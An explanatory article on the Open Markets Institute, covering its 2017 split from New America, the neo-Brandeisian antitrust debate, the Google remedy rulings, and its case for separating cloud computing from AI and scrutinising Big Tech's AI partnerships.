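# The Open Markets Institute and Its Anti-Monopoly Critique of the AI Industry

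## The anti-monopoly movement and the institute's founding in 2017

The Open Markets Institute is a think tank in Washington, with an office in Brussels, that studies monopolies and campaigns to break them up or regulate them. Barry Lynn founded it in September 2017 after being dismissed by New America, a larger Washington think tank that took money from Google. The institute works on farming, medicine and transport as well as technology, but AI has become one of its main concerns. It argues that a few corporations are using their power over chips, cloud computing, data and distribution to control AI too, and that governments should stop them with antitrust law and rules like those for electric utilities. This argument is part of an older dispute about what antitrust law is for.

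### What antitrust is for

Antitrust law, which most countries call competition law, prohibits monopolization, anticompetitive agreements and mergers that reduce competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Antitrust Laws* lists three core American statutes: the Sherman Act of 1890, and the Clayton Act and Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. None of them makes it illegal simply to be a monopoly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a firm from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals rather than by offering customers something better. It is often hard to tell which a firm has done.

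Since the late 1970s, American courts have mostly used the consumer welfare standard to decide antitrust cases. Under this standard, courts should judge conduct mainly by its effect on consumers, through price, output and quality. Robert Bork, then a Yale law professor, made the case for it in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), and the Supreme Court quoted him approvingly a year later. A judge who follows Bork has no reason to block a merger that puts a hundred small suppliers out of business if shoppers pay less for the same goods.

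The anti-monopoly school thinks that judge has missed most of what matters. Its members, known as neo-Brandeisians after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, hold that antitrust should also limit private power over workers, rival businesses and democracy. Lynn's institute belongs to this school and states its case very strongly. The institute's *Democracy and Ideology* blames the corporate consolidation that followed Bork's victory for causing or worsening "almost every major political, economic, and social ill" in the country. It's hard to imagine evidence that could support a claim that broad. Lynn was more specific when he testified to Congress in 2022. He said consumer welfare thinking cleared the way for the destruction of independent businesses. A price test does not count the harm to the owners of those businesses.

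Google's shopping results show how far apart the two views can be. Google search is free for users. When someone searched for a product, Google put its own comparison-shopping service at the top of the page and pushed rival comparison sites far down. This is self-preferencing, in which a platform's owner favors its own products over those of rivals that depend on the platform. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated and closed the case in January 2013. The commissioners reasoned that changes to the results could plausibly be improvements for users even if they hurt particular competitors. The European Commission looked at much the same conduct and in June 2017 fined Google €2.42 billion, about $2.7 billion at the time. The anti-monopoly school thought the European decision was plainly right, because a single company was deciding which businesses the public could find.

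The contrast is a little less sharp than it looks, because European law has its own test for abuse of a dominant position and the Commission argued that shoppers had lost out too. Defenders of the consumer welfare standard can also count worse quality or less innovation as a harm, even when a service is free. But someone has to prove that harm, and nobody can observe the comparison sites that would have developed if Google had ranked them fairly.

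Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading American antitrust scholar, put the main objection to the school in *Is Antitrust's Consumer Welfare Principle Imperiled?* (2019). A court can at least try to measure prices and output, but not whether private power has been limited, and a judge who must weigh wages, prices and the number of surviving shops against one another can justify nearly any verdict. Hovenkamp also argued that protecting less efficient firms raises prices for consumers, because those firms need high prices to survive. This concern applies to the institute's campaign on the Robinson-Patman Act, a 1936 law against price discrimination that restricts the discounts suppliers may give big buyers. Critics have long said that the law props up small shops at their customers' expense.

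Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor, replied in *After Consumer Welfare, Now What?* (2018) that courts should protect the competitive process rather than try to maximize consumer welfare. They would ask whether conduct is a normal part of competing or an attempt to suppress competition. Wu thought judges are better at answering that question than at predicting prices, and that the consumer welfare standard is vaguer in practice than its defenders admit. Lina Khan, who worked for Lynn before she became the best-known member of the New Brandeis school, added in *The New Brandeis Movement* (2018) that the school does not think big is always bad. Where an industry tends naturally toward monopoly, she would regulate the monopolist rather than break it up.

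Wu's reply partly answers the vagueness charge by giving judges a kind of question they already know. It doesn't settle the shopping case, where the whole dispute was whether Google's new results page was competition or suppression. It also doesn't remove the drawback Hovenkamp pointed to, which Wu says is sometimes worth accepting.

### The break with New America

Lynn's team spent eight years as the Open Markets program inside New America. New America's donors included Google and Eric Schmidt, who chaired Google's parent company Alphabet and had once chaired New America's board. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018), which draws on internal emails and more than three dozen interviews, reports that Google, Schmidt and the Schmidt family foundation had given a total of nearly $20 million.

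Emails obtained by The Intercept (2017) show friction a year before the split. In June 2016, Lynn was about to hold a conference on corporate concentration, with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, asked him why his colleagues and Google had not heard about it from him. Lynn answered that he had told colleagues and that his team did not normally alert outside companies to its work. Slaughter replied that she was trying to expand the relationship with Google and that he should think about how he was "imperiling funding for others." She wrote this a year before the European fine, but early coverage, including The Intercept's *Google-Funded Think Tank Fired Google Critics After They Dared Criticize Google* (2017), ran the line right after her 2017 email about parting ways, so it is easy to mistake for a reaction to the fine.

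When the fine came, Lynn posted a statement of about 150 words praising the Commission. Two days later, Slaughter told him that Open Markets had to leave. In an email reported by The New York Times and quoted in Hackett (2017), *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader*, she insisted that the decision was "in no way based on the content" of his work and accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole." She gave him two months to quietly spin off the program and its eight full-time employees, with an agreed story in which neither side disparaged the other. Lynn instead went to the Times, which published its story on August 30, 2017. New America fired him the same day.

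Only the reason for the split is in serious dispute. Lynn wrote in The Washington Post that Google had threatened to withdraw its funding over the statement, as Morris (2017) summarized in *Fired Google Critic Says Monopoly Power Puts 'All Society at Risk'*. Slaughter called the implication that Google had lobbied for the expulsion "absolutely false." In *New America's Response to the New York Times*, Slaughter (2017) attributed the expulsion to Lynn's "repeated refusal to adhere to New America's standards of openness and institutional collegiality." Google denied that it had played any part or threatened to withdraw funding, but its spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that Schmidt was displeased, which matches Lynn's account.

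Some of Slaughter's explanation fits the events badly. A commentator in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* pointed out that an employer with a personnel problem fires the person, while one with a program problem spins out the program and wishes it well. Slaughter planned to send a group of young researchers out under a boss she considered dishonest. She said that she wanted to keep the team together and that Lynn ran a "carefully planned campaign" against New America, as Morris (2017) reported in *'Censored' by Google, Barry Lynn Doubles Down on Anti-Monopoly Crusade*.

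The emails that The Intercept described mention a Google employee's request for notice of the team's events or articles. They contain no demand from Google that Lynn leave and no explicit threat to withdraw money, though a donor that large may not need to make one. New America had forecast an $11 million fall in its net assets for 2017, and corporations' share of its revenue had risen from 5% to 12% in two years. At a staff meeting after the firing, Slaughter said that "basic courtesy" required warning donors about bad news, according to a recording that Cohen described. Google's money seems to have affected what Slaughter expected of Lynn, but it has not been proven that Google had him removed.

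### The institute's people, money and influence

The independent institute describes its mission as helping people ["relearn how to use competition policy"](Open Markets Institute) to build stronger democracies and fairer economies.

The Open Markets Institute's *Our People* lists 21 staff. Arnav Rao leads the institute's AI policy work. Others who write on AI include the legal director, Sandeep Vaheesan, and Max von Thun, who runs the Brussels office. That office has expanded and now has an advisory council, whose members include Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission.

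Courtney Radsch directs the institute's media center, which opened in 2019 as the Center for Journalism and Liberty. In 2026 the institute renamed it the Center for Media and Digital Governance. In the institute's announcement of the new name, Radsch explained that the danger to journalism used to come from platforms that captured its advertising and readers, and now also comes from cloud computing and AI development.

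The institute is small next to the companies it takes on. In 2024 it took in $2.87 million, all of it from contributions, and spent $3.92 million, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Open Markets Institute*. It was left with net assets of $1.85 million, so it could not run many more deficits of that size. Its income has varied widely, falling from a peak of $5.04 million in 2019 to $2.59 million the year after.

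The institute says it accepts no corporate sponsorship, a sensible rule given how it began. The Open Markets Institute's *Funders and Supporters* (2021) lists the Knight Foundation first, above $1 million, followed by foundations such as Hewlett, Kauffman and Nathan Cummings. One of the two donors above $1 million is anonymous, as is the only one between $500,000 and $1 million, so outsiders can't check whether they have a stake in the institute's work. More recently, the Ford Foundation granted the institute $715,000 for the two years to September 2026, and Hewlett gave $300,000 in October 2024. In 2025 the institute also took part in a charity fundraiser run by the Proton Foundation, which controls the company behind Proton Mail, a competitor of Google's Gmail. The Open Markets Institute's *Building a Democratic Digital Future Together* thanks Proton and describes joint advocacy for stronger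 antitrust enforcement. The foundation is a nonprofit and so not strictly a corporate sponsor, but its company has an interest in such enforcement.

Lynn has had most of his influence through people who worked for him. Khan joined his program at New America before law school. As a law student she wrote *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), which argued that antitrust's focus on short-term prices had obscured Amazon's power. She was later the institute's legal director. As chair of the FTC from June 2021 to January 2025, she sued Amazon and opened an inquiry into deals between big technology firms and AI developers. Sarah Miller, Lynn's former deputy, founded another anti-monopoly group, the American Economic Liberties Project, in 2020, and Matt Stoller went with her.

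The institute makes a larger claim in its profile of Lynn, *Our People » Barry Lynn*, which says the Biden administration "fully embraced" his efforts and the Trump administration "largely" did. Khan's appointment supports the claim about Biden. The claim about Trump has some support, since his Justice Department continued both of the government's monopoly cases against Google. But the department had filed the search case in October 2020, before Khan's appointment, and many people besides Lynn wanted it.

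### Breakups in court

Those two cases tested the remedy the institute cares about most. Structural separation means forbidding one firm to own two lines of business whose interests conflict, and the institute would apply it to cloud computing and AI, among other things. The alternative is a behavioral remedy, in which a firm is ordered or promises to act differently but its ownership doesn't change. Supporters of separation argue that a company that still owns both businesses will keep looking for ways to favor itself, and a court will have to keep watching it.

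American judges have rarely ordered breakups. The last major company to be split up under Section 2 of the Sherman Act was AT&T, in 1984, according to the ABA Journal. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, chiefly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and, if that failed to restore competition, perhaps its Android operating system. Mehta refused in September 2025, writing that the government had "overreached" because Google had not used Chrome or Android to carry out the illegal restraints. He banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for Google's Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. The order lasts six years, and a technical committee will help enforce it, according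 to the opinion in Picker (2025), *Antitrust*.

Lynn called this "a slap on the wrist" in *Open Markets Responds to Google Search Remedies Decision* (2025) and urged the government to appeal. Mehta had described divestiture as messy and risky, but Lynn answered that leaving so much power in place was riskier.

The second case, over the software that sells advertising space on websites, looked more promising for a breakup. Publishers manage their space with an ad server, and an exchange runs the auctions among advertisers. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, found that Google had monopolized both markets and had illegally tied the two products together, as the Justice Department (2025) recorded in its proposed judgment. Mehta's reason for letting Google keep Chrome would not apply here, because AdX was half of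 the illegal tie.

The Justice Department argued that anything short of a sale would turn the court and the government into "ad tech bureaucrats," forever policing a company that had every reason to resist. Google replied that the government's own lead economist had conceded under questioning that well-crafted and enforced behavioral remedies would make divestiture unnecessary. Digiday reported that Brinkema also wondered at trial who could buy AdX, since a buyer like Microsoft would face its own antitrust review, and noted that appeals could delay a sale for years in a fast-changing market.

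On September 2, 2026, Brinkema rejected the sale of AdX and the government's fallback plan for DFP, and instead ordered Google to change its conduct. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that often opposes the anti-monopoly school, welcomed the decision. In ITIF's *Court's Rejection of Google Ad Tech Breakup Is a Win* (2026), analyst Jack Nicastro stressed that Brinkema had found Google's purchases of the ad companies DoubleClick and AdMeld lawful, and argued that this made a breakup the wrong remedy. The Justice Department also praised the conduct rules as "substantial" but left open the option of an appeal, Law360 reported in *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

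In a statement from the Open Markets Institute, Lynn called both judges' decisions "simple acts of cowardice" and accused the courts of abandoning laws that Congress had written. Once the full opinion was public, the institute called it an "embarrassing capitulation." The charge of cowardice is hard to reconcile with the record, because both judges ruled against Google, one of the world's richest companies, on liability, and both had reasons for not going further. Lynn's criticism of the result is stronger, since Google lost both cases and still owns everything it owned before.

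In November 2025 the FTC also lost its attempt to make Meta, Facebook's parent, give up Instagram and WhatsApp, because the judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the government has so far failed in all three of its attempts to break up big technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. Lynn now puts more of his hope in state attorneys general, state legislatures and voters.

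## The case that a few firms are coming to control AI, and the plan to separate the cloud, 2023 to 2026

The Open Markets Institute wants governments to act on AI before any company has a monopoly. By the time judges ruled on breaking up Google and Meta, most of the purchases and contracts at issue were more than ten years old. The institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) connected the debates about generative AI and monopoly, which had mostly been separate. It argued that control of AI by a handful of companies would worsen misinformation, the decline of news, the surveillance of users and the exploitation of workers.

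A year later, Max von Thun and Daniel Hanley worked out the economics in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (2024). The project was supported by the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser, a competitor to Google's Chrome. Von Thun and Hanley conceded that the technology giants had "yet to fully entrench their power" over AI, but took this as a reason to hurry, since antitrust enforcement had so often come too late.

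### Five advantages

Von Thun and Hanley expected plenty of competition among AI applications, but they worried about the inputs that makers of those applications and the underlying foundation models have to buy or borrow. They sorted these into computing power, data, capital, ecosystems and technical expertise.

Training or running a large model takes a great deal of computing power. In 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled roughly two-thirds of the cloud market, with Google a distant third. Von Thun and Hanley also cited estimates that Nvidia had about 80% to 95% of the market for designing the most advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC had a similar share of manufacturing them. Nvidia's position rests partly on CUDA, the software developers use to adapt its chips to their needs. The cloud companies were designing their own chips, but von Thun and Hanley thought this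 would do little for anyone else.

The cloud figure has hardly changed. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) gave the same three companies two-thirds of the market, and Duffy, in *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*, put them at nearly two-thirds in 2026. The three have therefore grown about as fast as their competitors combined. They look like an entrenched oligopoly that is not pulling further ahead. The chip estimates, from January 2024 for Nvidia and March 2023 for TSMC, describe the start of the AI boom and don't show how much business the cloud companies' own chips have taken since.

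Much of the text that models learn from is public, but someone has to collect, clean and label it. A rich company can do more of that work and can better afford licenses or lawsuits. The big platforms also hold private data from search, social media and cloud services. Von Thun and Hanley expect a "data feedback loop" to widen a company's lead once it has released an AI product. If the product is popular, the company can record how people use it and improve the next version, which attracts more users, who produce more data.

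Von Thun and Hanley predicted that this loop would make it "exceptionally difficult" for newcomers to challenge the leaders. But the prediction depends on how much each additional user improves a model, which they didn't measure. If users beyond the first million improve a model very little, a newcomer needs a sizable user base but not the largest one.

On capital, von Thun and Hanley cited figures showing that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple held about $414 billion in cash between them. These companies could absorb losses that would put a startup out of business. Meta, for example, had lost more than $40 billion on its virtual reality division. Startups therefore took billions of dollars from the companies they hoped to compete with.

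Those giants also own the products through which people encounter AI. Google could put its Gemini chatbot in its search engine and Microsoft could build its Copilot assistant into Office, while an independent developer had to find its own customers. Von Thun and Hanley called these sets of linked products ecosystems. They acknowledged that AI might also create new ones, and cited OpenAI's store for customized versions of ChatGPT.

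Their argument about expertise is the weakest of the five. They cite a survey in which 72% of British IT managers had trouble recruiting AI staff. Most of those managers were presumably not trying to build the world's best model, and a general shortage of staff doesn't show that a few companies control the supply. Skilled people can also leave those companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which is now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

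### How a cloud owner could squeeze a rival

Control of an input is most worrying when the seller also competes with the buyer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to AI developers and also offer their own AI models.

In a hypothetical example, an independent developer pays a cloud company $60 for computing out of every $100 of revenue, which leaves a margin of $40 for everything else. The cloud company then raises its price by 10% but exempts its own model from the increase. The developer now pays $66 and keeps $34, so its margin has fallen by 15%. If the developer raises its own prices to recover the $6, customers have a reason to switch to the cloud company's model.

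However, the price rise could lose the cloud company a good customer. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the company makes $20 of profit on the original $60. The rise brings in another $6 if the developer stays, but the company loses the $20 if the developer leaves. The rise therefore increases expected profit only if the chance of losing the developer is below about 23%.

This objection holds when the developer can move cheaply, other clouds have room for it, and the cloud company would struggle to fill the machines it leaves behind. It fails when chips are so scarce that another customer will take the capacity at once. It is also much weaker if the developer's customers would switch to the cloud company's own model, because the profit from those customers would make up for the lost rent. The largest AI developers can usually protect themselves by spreading their work over several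 clouds and bargaining. A smaller developer that has built everything around one cloud is more exposed.

A cloud company could also favor its own model without changing its prices, by giving it first access to new chips or a better place in the menu of models it offers businesses. Von Thun and Hanley acknowledge that some of the practices they warn about are only potential concerns, which they infer from how the same companies behaved in older markets. Google's treatment of rival shopping sites makes that inference reasonable, but it isn't evidence that any company has disadvantaged an AI developer in this way.

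### Equal access, separation and utility regulation

The mildest remedy the institute proposes is a duty of equal access, which would require a cloud company to serve other developers on the same terms as its own. This remedy is weaker than it sounds, because in the example the cloud company could comply by charging its own developers $66 too. The company would lose nothing, since the extra $6 would move between its own divisions, but the outside developer would still be $6 worse off.

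Portability and interoperability rules would help more with that problem, because they would let customers move their data elsewhere and use services from several clouds together. If a cloud provider raised its prices, a developer could then credibly threaten to leave, provided other clouds had enough capacity for it.

Separation would remove the motive for favoritism, because if Amazon had to sell its cloud business, the new owner would have no AI model to favor unless it built one. The 2023 report called for separating the cloud from the largest platforms outright, whereas von Thun and Hanley wanted structural separation "where necessary." Selling the three big clouds to new owners would not make the cloud market less concentrated, though. The three independent companies would still have two-thirds of it and could still overcharge customers who found it hard to leave.

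That is why the institute also wants public utility regulation, which requires the owner of an essential service to supply all customers on fair and equal terms. Its *Engineering the Cloud Commons* goes further and treats the cloud as a single integrated system that governments should regulate for resilience and security as well as openness. In *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act*, von Thun calls cloud infrastructure "as essential to our economies as electricity or water."

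Both parts of the plan have a precedent in EU law. Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026) points out that EU law already requires energy and telecommunications companies to unbundle infrastructure from services and to give third parties access without discrimination. It has no equivalent for the cloud.

The comparison with electricity is imperfect because cloud services are harder for a regulator to price. A power company sells much the same product every year, while a cloud company sells a long and changing list of services on chips that date quickly. Setting prices too low would discourage companies from building the data centers that would ease a shortage. Separation also has a drawback, because a company that owns both a cloud and a model can design its chips, data centers and software to work together. Whether these drawbacks outweigh the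 benefits depends largely on how often cloud owners would otherwise squeeze their rivals, and the institute has so far offered more reasoning than measurement on that point.

### The cloud plan in Europe

In February 2026 the institute turned these ideas into a program for the EU. *Taming the Hyperscalers*, by von Thun and Colville, calls for Amazon, Google and Microsoft to give up their cloud businesses, or at least to accept functional separation, in which a company keeps a business but must run it at arm's length. As interim steps, it recommends a formal duty to offer access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, a central EU body to oversee the dominant providers, and easier private lawsuits. It also urges the European Commission to move faster in applying the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to the cloud.

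The DMA sets duties in advance for companies designated as gatekeepers, so the Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse first. The usual test for designation includes at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure don't meet it, but the Commission may still designate a service it finds to be an important gateway with an entrenched position. It opened investigations into both services in November 2025.

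On the Open Markets Institute's *Reports & White Papers* page, the summary of a brief dated September 3, 2026 states that AWS and Azure "were designated as gatekeepers under the DMA," but neither had been. In a June 25 press release, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the European Commission announced only a preliminary view that the two should be designated, and gave both companies a chance to reply. The institute's own statement that day, *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, correctly called the decision preliminary.

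In early October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the final decision was still a draft. No final decision came in November. Two unnamed sources have since told Reuters that designation is coming, according to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026), but the Commission had not confirmed it as of December 6.

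The European Commission's preliminary findings support much of the institute's diagnosis. The Commission found that AWS and Azure appeared to benefit from lock-in and high switching costs. It also found that their AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when customers chose a cloud, and that the two seemed to keep much of the new demand created by AI within their own ecosystems.

If the Commission confirms these findings, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply. Stan explains that they would have to stop favoring their own products, work with rival services and let customers move their data. They could be fined up to 10% of their global sales, or 20% for repeated breaches. Amazon replied in June that the EU already regulates the cloud through the Data Act and that more rules could deter investment.

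George Colville, who wrote the September 3 brief, thinks designation is "likely to make little difference" unless the EU also updates the DMA. The DMA's duties were written with consumer platforms in mind, and he and von Thun want them to cover anticompetitive practices specific to the cloud. They also want an investigation of Google Cloud. The institute warned in June that leaving Google out could give it an unfair advantage. Designation would not by itself force a separation, because the DMA lets the Commission impose a structural remedy only on a company that has systematically broken the rules, which takes at least three findings of non-compliance in eight years.

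Manganelli (2026), in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, also doubts the fit, arguing that the DMA was designed for two-sided platforms, such as an app store that stands between developers and phone users. A cloud is more like a supplier, several steps up the chain from the final customer. The Commission must have some doubts too, since it opened a third investigation into whether the DMA's current duties work for the cloud at all.

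The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group usually skeptical of antitrust intervention, makes a similar observation in *Clouded Judgment*, noting that these would be the first designations to rest entirely on qualitative criteria. The paper argues that the Commission has confused being big with being a gatekeeper. Colville would rewrite the law to fit the cloud, while ICLE would leave the cloud out unless the Commission can prove each of the law's conditions. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, observed in 2025 that the switching and portability rules in the DMA and the Data Act were "largely untested." From January 2027, the Data Act will ban charges for switching clouds, so there should soon be some evidence on how many customers leave when they can do so without a charge.

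A week after the DMA brief, the institute published *Exit Strategy*, a brief by Giorgos Verdi, Colville and Dora Wierzbicka on the Tech Sovereignty Package that the Commission had unveiled in June. The package would invest in European AI, chips, cloud infrastructure and open-source software. The three see promise in it but want firmer safeguards to keep the money from reaching the dominant foreign companies it is meant to replace. Their concern is sensible, since a general subsidy for cloud computing would go mostly to the companies that already sell most of it.

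Sovereignty and competition are different goals, but the institute tends to treat them as one. If Amazon sold AWS, Europe would still depend on an American cloud company, though an independent one. A European cloud monopoly would satisfy many advocates of sovereignty but ought to alarm the institute.

### Competition among AI models

The diagnosis fits the cloud better than it fits AI models. The OECD describes the cloud as highly concentrated in many countries, but it has found that leadership among models is contested and prices are falling. Falling prices don't quite refute von Thun and Hanley, who expect rich companies to sell at a loss until their competitors run out of money. However, two of those competitors have gained money instead.

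In 2024, von Thun and Hanley treated OpenAI and Anthropic as startups that depended on the tech giants. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* now lists both beside Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as the "powerful corporations" leading the change. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Neon third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had no model in the top three, despite their cash, data and customers.

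The institute could answer that OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded with the giants' money and computing power, which is true and matters for who profits. But under the theory, incumbents should have turned their advantages into control of AI, and the best models now come from companies that started without a search engine, office software or a cloud. Adding these companies to the list of dominant firms updates the list but doesn't explain why the five advantages didn't stop them.

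Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also complicate the diagnosis. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. A business that dislikes OpenAI's prices can therefore use a free model nearly as good as the leader. But it still needs computers to run the model, and these often belong to a large cloud company, so open weights weaken the case for alarm about models but have little effect on the case about the cloud.

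Economists have a reason to expect the top of the market to narrow anyway. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several can. Training such a model costs an enormous amount, while serving another customer costs little, so two companies that train equally good models spend that enormous amount twice. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, and the open-weight models support that prediction. Several companies are still training models at the frontier, perhaps because investors keep funding them in the hope of backing the one that survives.

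If Vipra and Korinek are right, splitting a leading AI developer into two competing ones would be a poor remedy. Each would have to pay for its own training, and one would probably pull ahead again. Rules on quality, safety and fair access would suit such a company better, much as Khan has argued for natural monopolies. The same objection does not apply to separating different layers of the business. Vipra and Korinek want antitrust authorities to stop a monopoly in models from spreading into the applications built on them, and the institute's plan applies the same reasoning to the cloud, the layer beneath the models.

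## The campaign against Big Tech's partnerships with AI developers, 2023 to 2026

The Open Markets Institute also wants regulators to police AI partnerships, because a law that stopped cloud companies from building their own AI models would achieve little if they could put billions of dollars into someone else's. In these partnerships, a large technology firm gives an AI developer money or computing power in return for equity, business or access to its models. By 2024 Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, while Google and Amazon had together put about $6 billion into Anthropic. The institute argues that such deals can reduce competition as much as a merger would.

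### Mergers in all but name

A developer that can't afford the computing power for a large model partners with a company that has plenty. In return, that company gets a share of the developer's future success, a big customer for its cloud, and early or exclusive use of the developer's models.

Von Thun and Hanley expect both partners to compete less hard once they have made a deal. They wrote that OpenAI had "little, if any, incentive to compete aggressively with Microsoft" while it relied on Microsoft's money and computers. Microsoft also had a reason to hold back, because a Microsoft chatbot that took business from OpenAI would reduce the return on its investment in OpenAI.

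To illustrate how this could work with invented figures, suppose that Microsoft can spend $60 on a new chatbot that will earn it $100, all from customers who would otherwise have brought OpenAI $100 in profit. With no stake in OpenAI, Microsoft would make $40, so it would build the chatbot. If it were owed 49% of OpenAI's profits, it would also lose $49 from that share and end up $9 worse off, so it wouldn't build it. This could happen even if Microsoft had no say in how OpenAI is run, but only if it expected OpenAI to make profits one day, since a loss-making company has no profits to share yet.

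Antitrust lawyers call the result a reverse killer acquisition. The buyer drops its own product and relies on the one it has bought into, whereas in an ordinary killer acquisition it shuts down the product it has bought. Von Thun and Hanley's example is Cortana, a voice assistant that Microsoft retired in 2023 as it introduced Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models. This is weak evidence, because a company would also retire an old assistant if it had a better one.

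The deals can also hurt companies outside them. OpenAI had to use Microsoft's Azure cloud, so Amazon and Google couldn't compete for the business of one of the world's largest buyers of computing power. The complaint about exclusivity applies mainly to Microsoft, because Anthropic's agreement with Amazon apparently had no such restriction. That agreement did, however, give Amazon's engineers and cloud customers privileged access to Anthropic's models.

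A large company can also take a startup's staff without investing in the startup. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million. Inflection remained a company but lost most of the people who could have made it a competitor. Von Thun and Hanley want merger law to cover this kind of mass hiring.

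### What the institute asked regulators to do

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023. Von Thun told Reuters that antitrust authorities should investigate such deals quickly and unwind them "if necessary." The institute republished his comments in *Microsoft, OpenAI tie-up comes under antitrust scrutiny*.

The next month the institute and six other groups sent the CMA questions, published as ARTICLE 19's *Submission to CMA on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024). They asked what OpenAI paid for computing power, whether Microsoft could see the inner workings of OpenAI's models, and which of Microsoft's own AI teams had shrunk since the partnership began. These were good questions to put to the CMA because only a regulator could make the companies answer them.

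The groups were less careful about what had happened at OpenAI two months earlier. Its board had fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Microsoft had offered jobs to him and the entire staff. Within days Altman had returned and most of the board was leaving. The groups concluded that "it is Microsoft that ultimately pulls the strings" on OpenAI's most important decisions.

A second submission, ICCL's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024), argued that Microsoft had probably gained control of OpenAI, which would make the deal a merger. It added that if Microsoft had not gained control, the Commission could still examine the deal under Article 101 of the EU treaty, which forbids anticompetitive agreements between independent companies.

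When the FTC, then under Lina Khan, opened its own inquiry in January 2024, Lynn said he was "thrilled." In his statement, *Open Markets Applauds FTC Investigation into Big Tech’s Generative AI Partnerships*, he recalled that the Open Markets Institute had already asked American and European enforcers to separate the big platforms from ownership of AI. Von Thun and Hanley later made the narrower request to cancel exclusive partnerships that unfairly limit competition.

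### Three legal tests for a 49% stake

In 2023 the press reported that Microsoft owned, or would come to own, 49% of OpenAI's for-profit arm. Regulators' power to review a stake of that size varies by jurisdiction.

The European Commission has to find that the investor has gained "decisive influence." This usually takes at least half the votes, but a smaller holding can be enough if it lets the investor push through or block major decisions. An investor with 49% of the votes might win every ballot if thousands of small shareholders own the rest, but could be outvoted every time if one person owns the other 51%.

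The UK test is easier to meet. The CMA needs to find only "material influence," which it associates with holdings of 25% or more. It sometimes reviews smaller holdings, such as Amazon's purchase of 16% of Deliveroo, a food delivery company, which it approved in 2020. The target must also have enough sales in the UK, or the two companies together must supply at least 25% of some product or service there.

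American law doesn't require the investor to have influence. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that it covers the purchase of "all or any part of the stock" of another company. The American agencies consider both whether an investor can influence the company and whether either of them now has less reason to compete. The lost $49 in the chatbot example would therefore count in an American case even if Microsoft had no influence over OpenAI, whereas in Europe it would matter only once the Commission had established control.

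All of this assumes that Microsoft had a 49% voting stake in OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesperson denied this, telling Fortune (2023) that the company owned no part of OpenAI and was only due a share of the profits that OpenAI paid out. The size of that share is also uncertain. The submission to the Commission cited a report of 49% once OpenAI had repaid its early investors, while von Thun and Hanley cited a report of 75%.

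The contracts the CMA later examined support Microsoft's distinction. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft could vote on little beyond the usual investor protections and had no right to appoint a director. OpenAI's nonprofit parent controlled the management and would receive any profits above a cap. Microsoft could thus have been owed 49% of the profits without any vote on who ran the company. This badly weakens the claim of control through ownership, but not the American concern about incentives, which depends on money rather than votes. An American court might still have had to decide whether a right to profits counts as stock.

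### What the authorities decided

Germany's cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, went first. German merger control can apply when a company gains only a "material competitive influence" over another, and the office concluded that Microsoft had gained this over OpenAI in 2019, or by 2021 at the latest. But the law also required OpenAI to have substantial activities in Germany, which it didn't have until 2023. Microsoft invested again that year, but the office found that the new deal had not deepened its influence. The office therefore closed the matter in November 2023 in *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, and warned that it would look again if Microsoft's influence grew.

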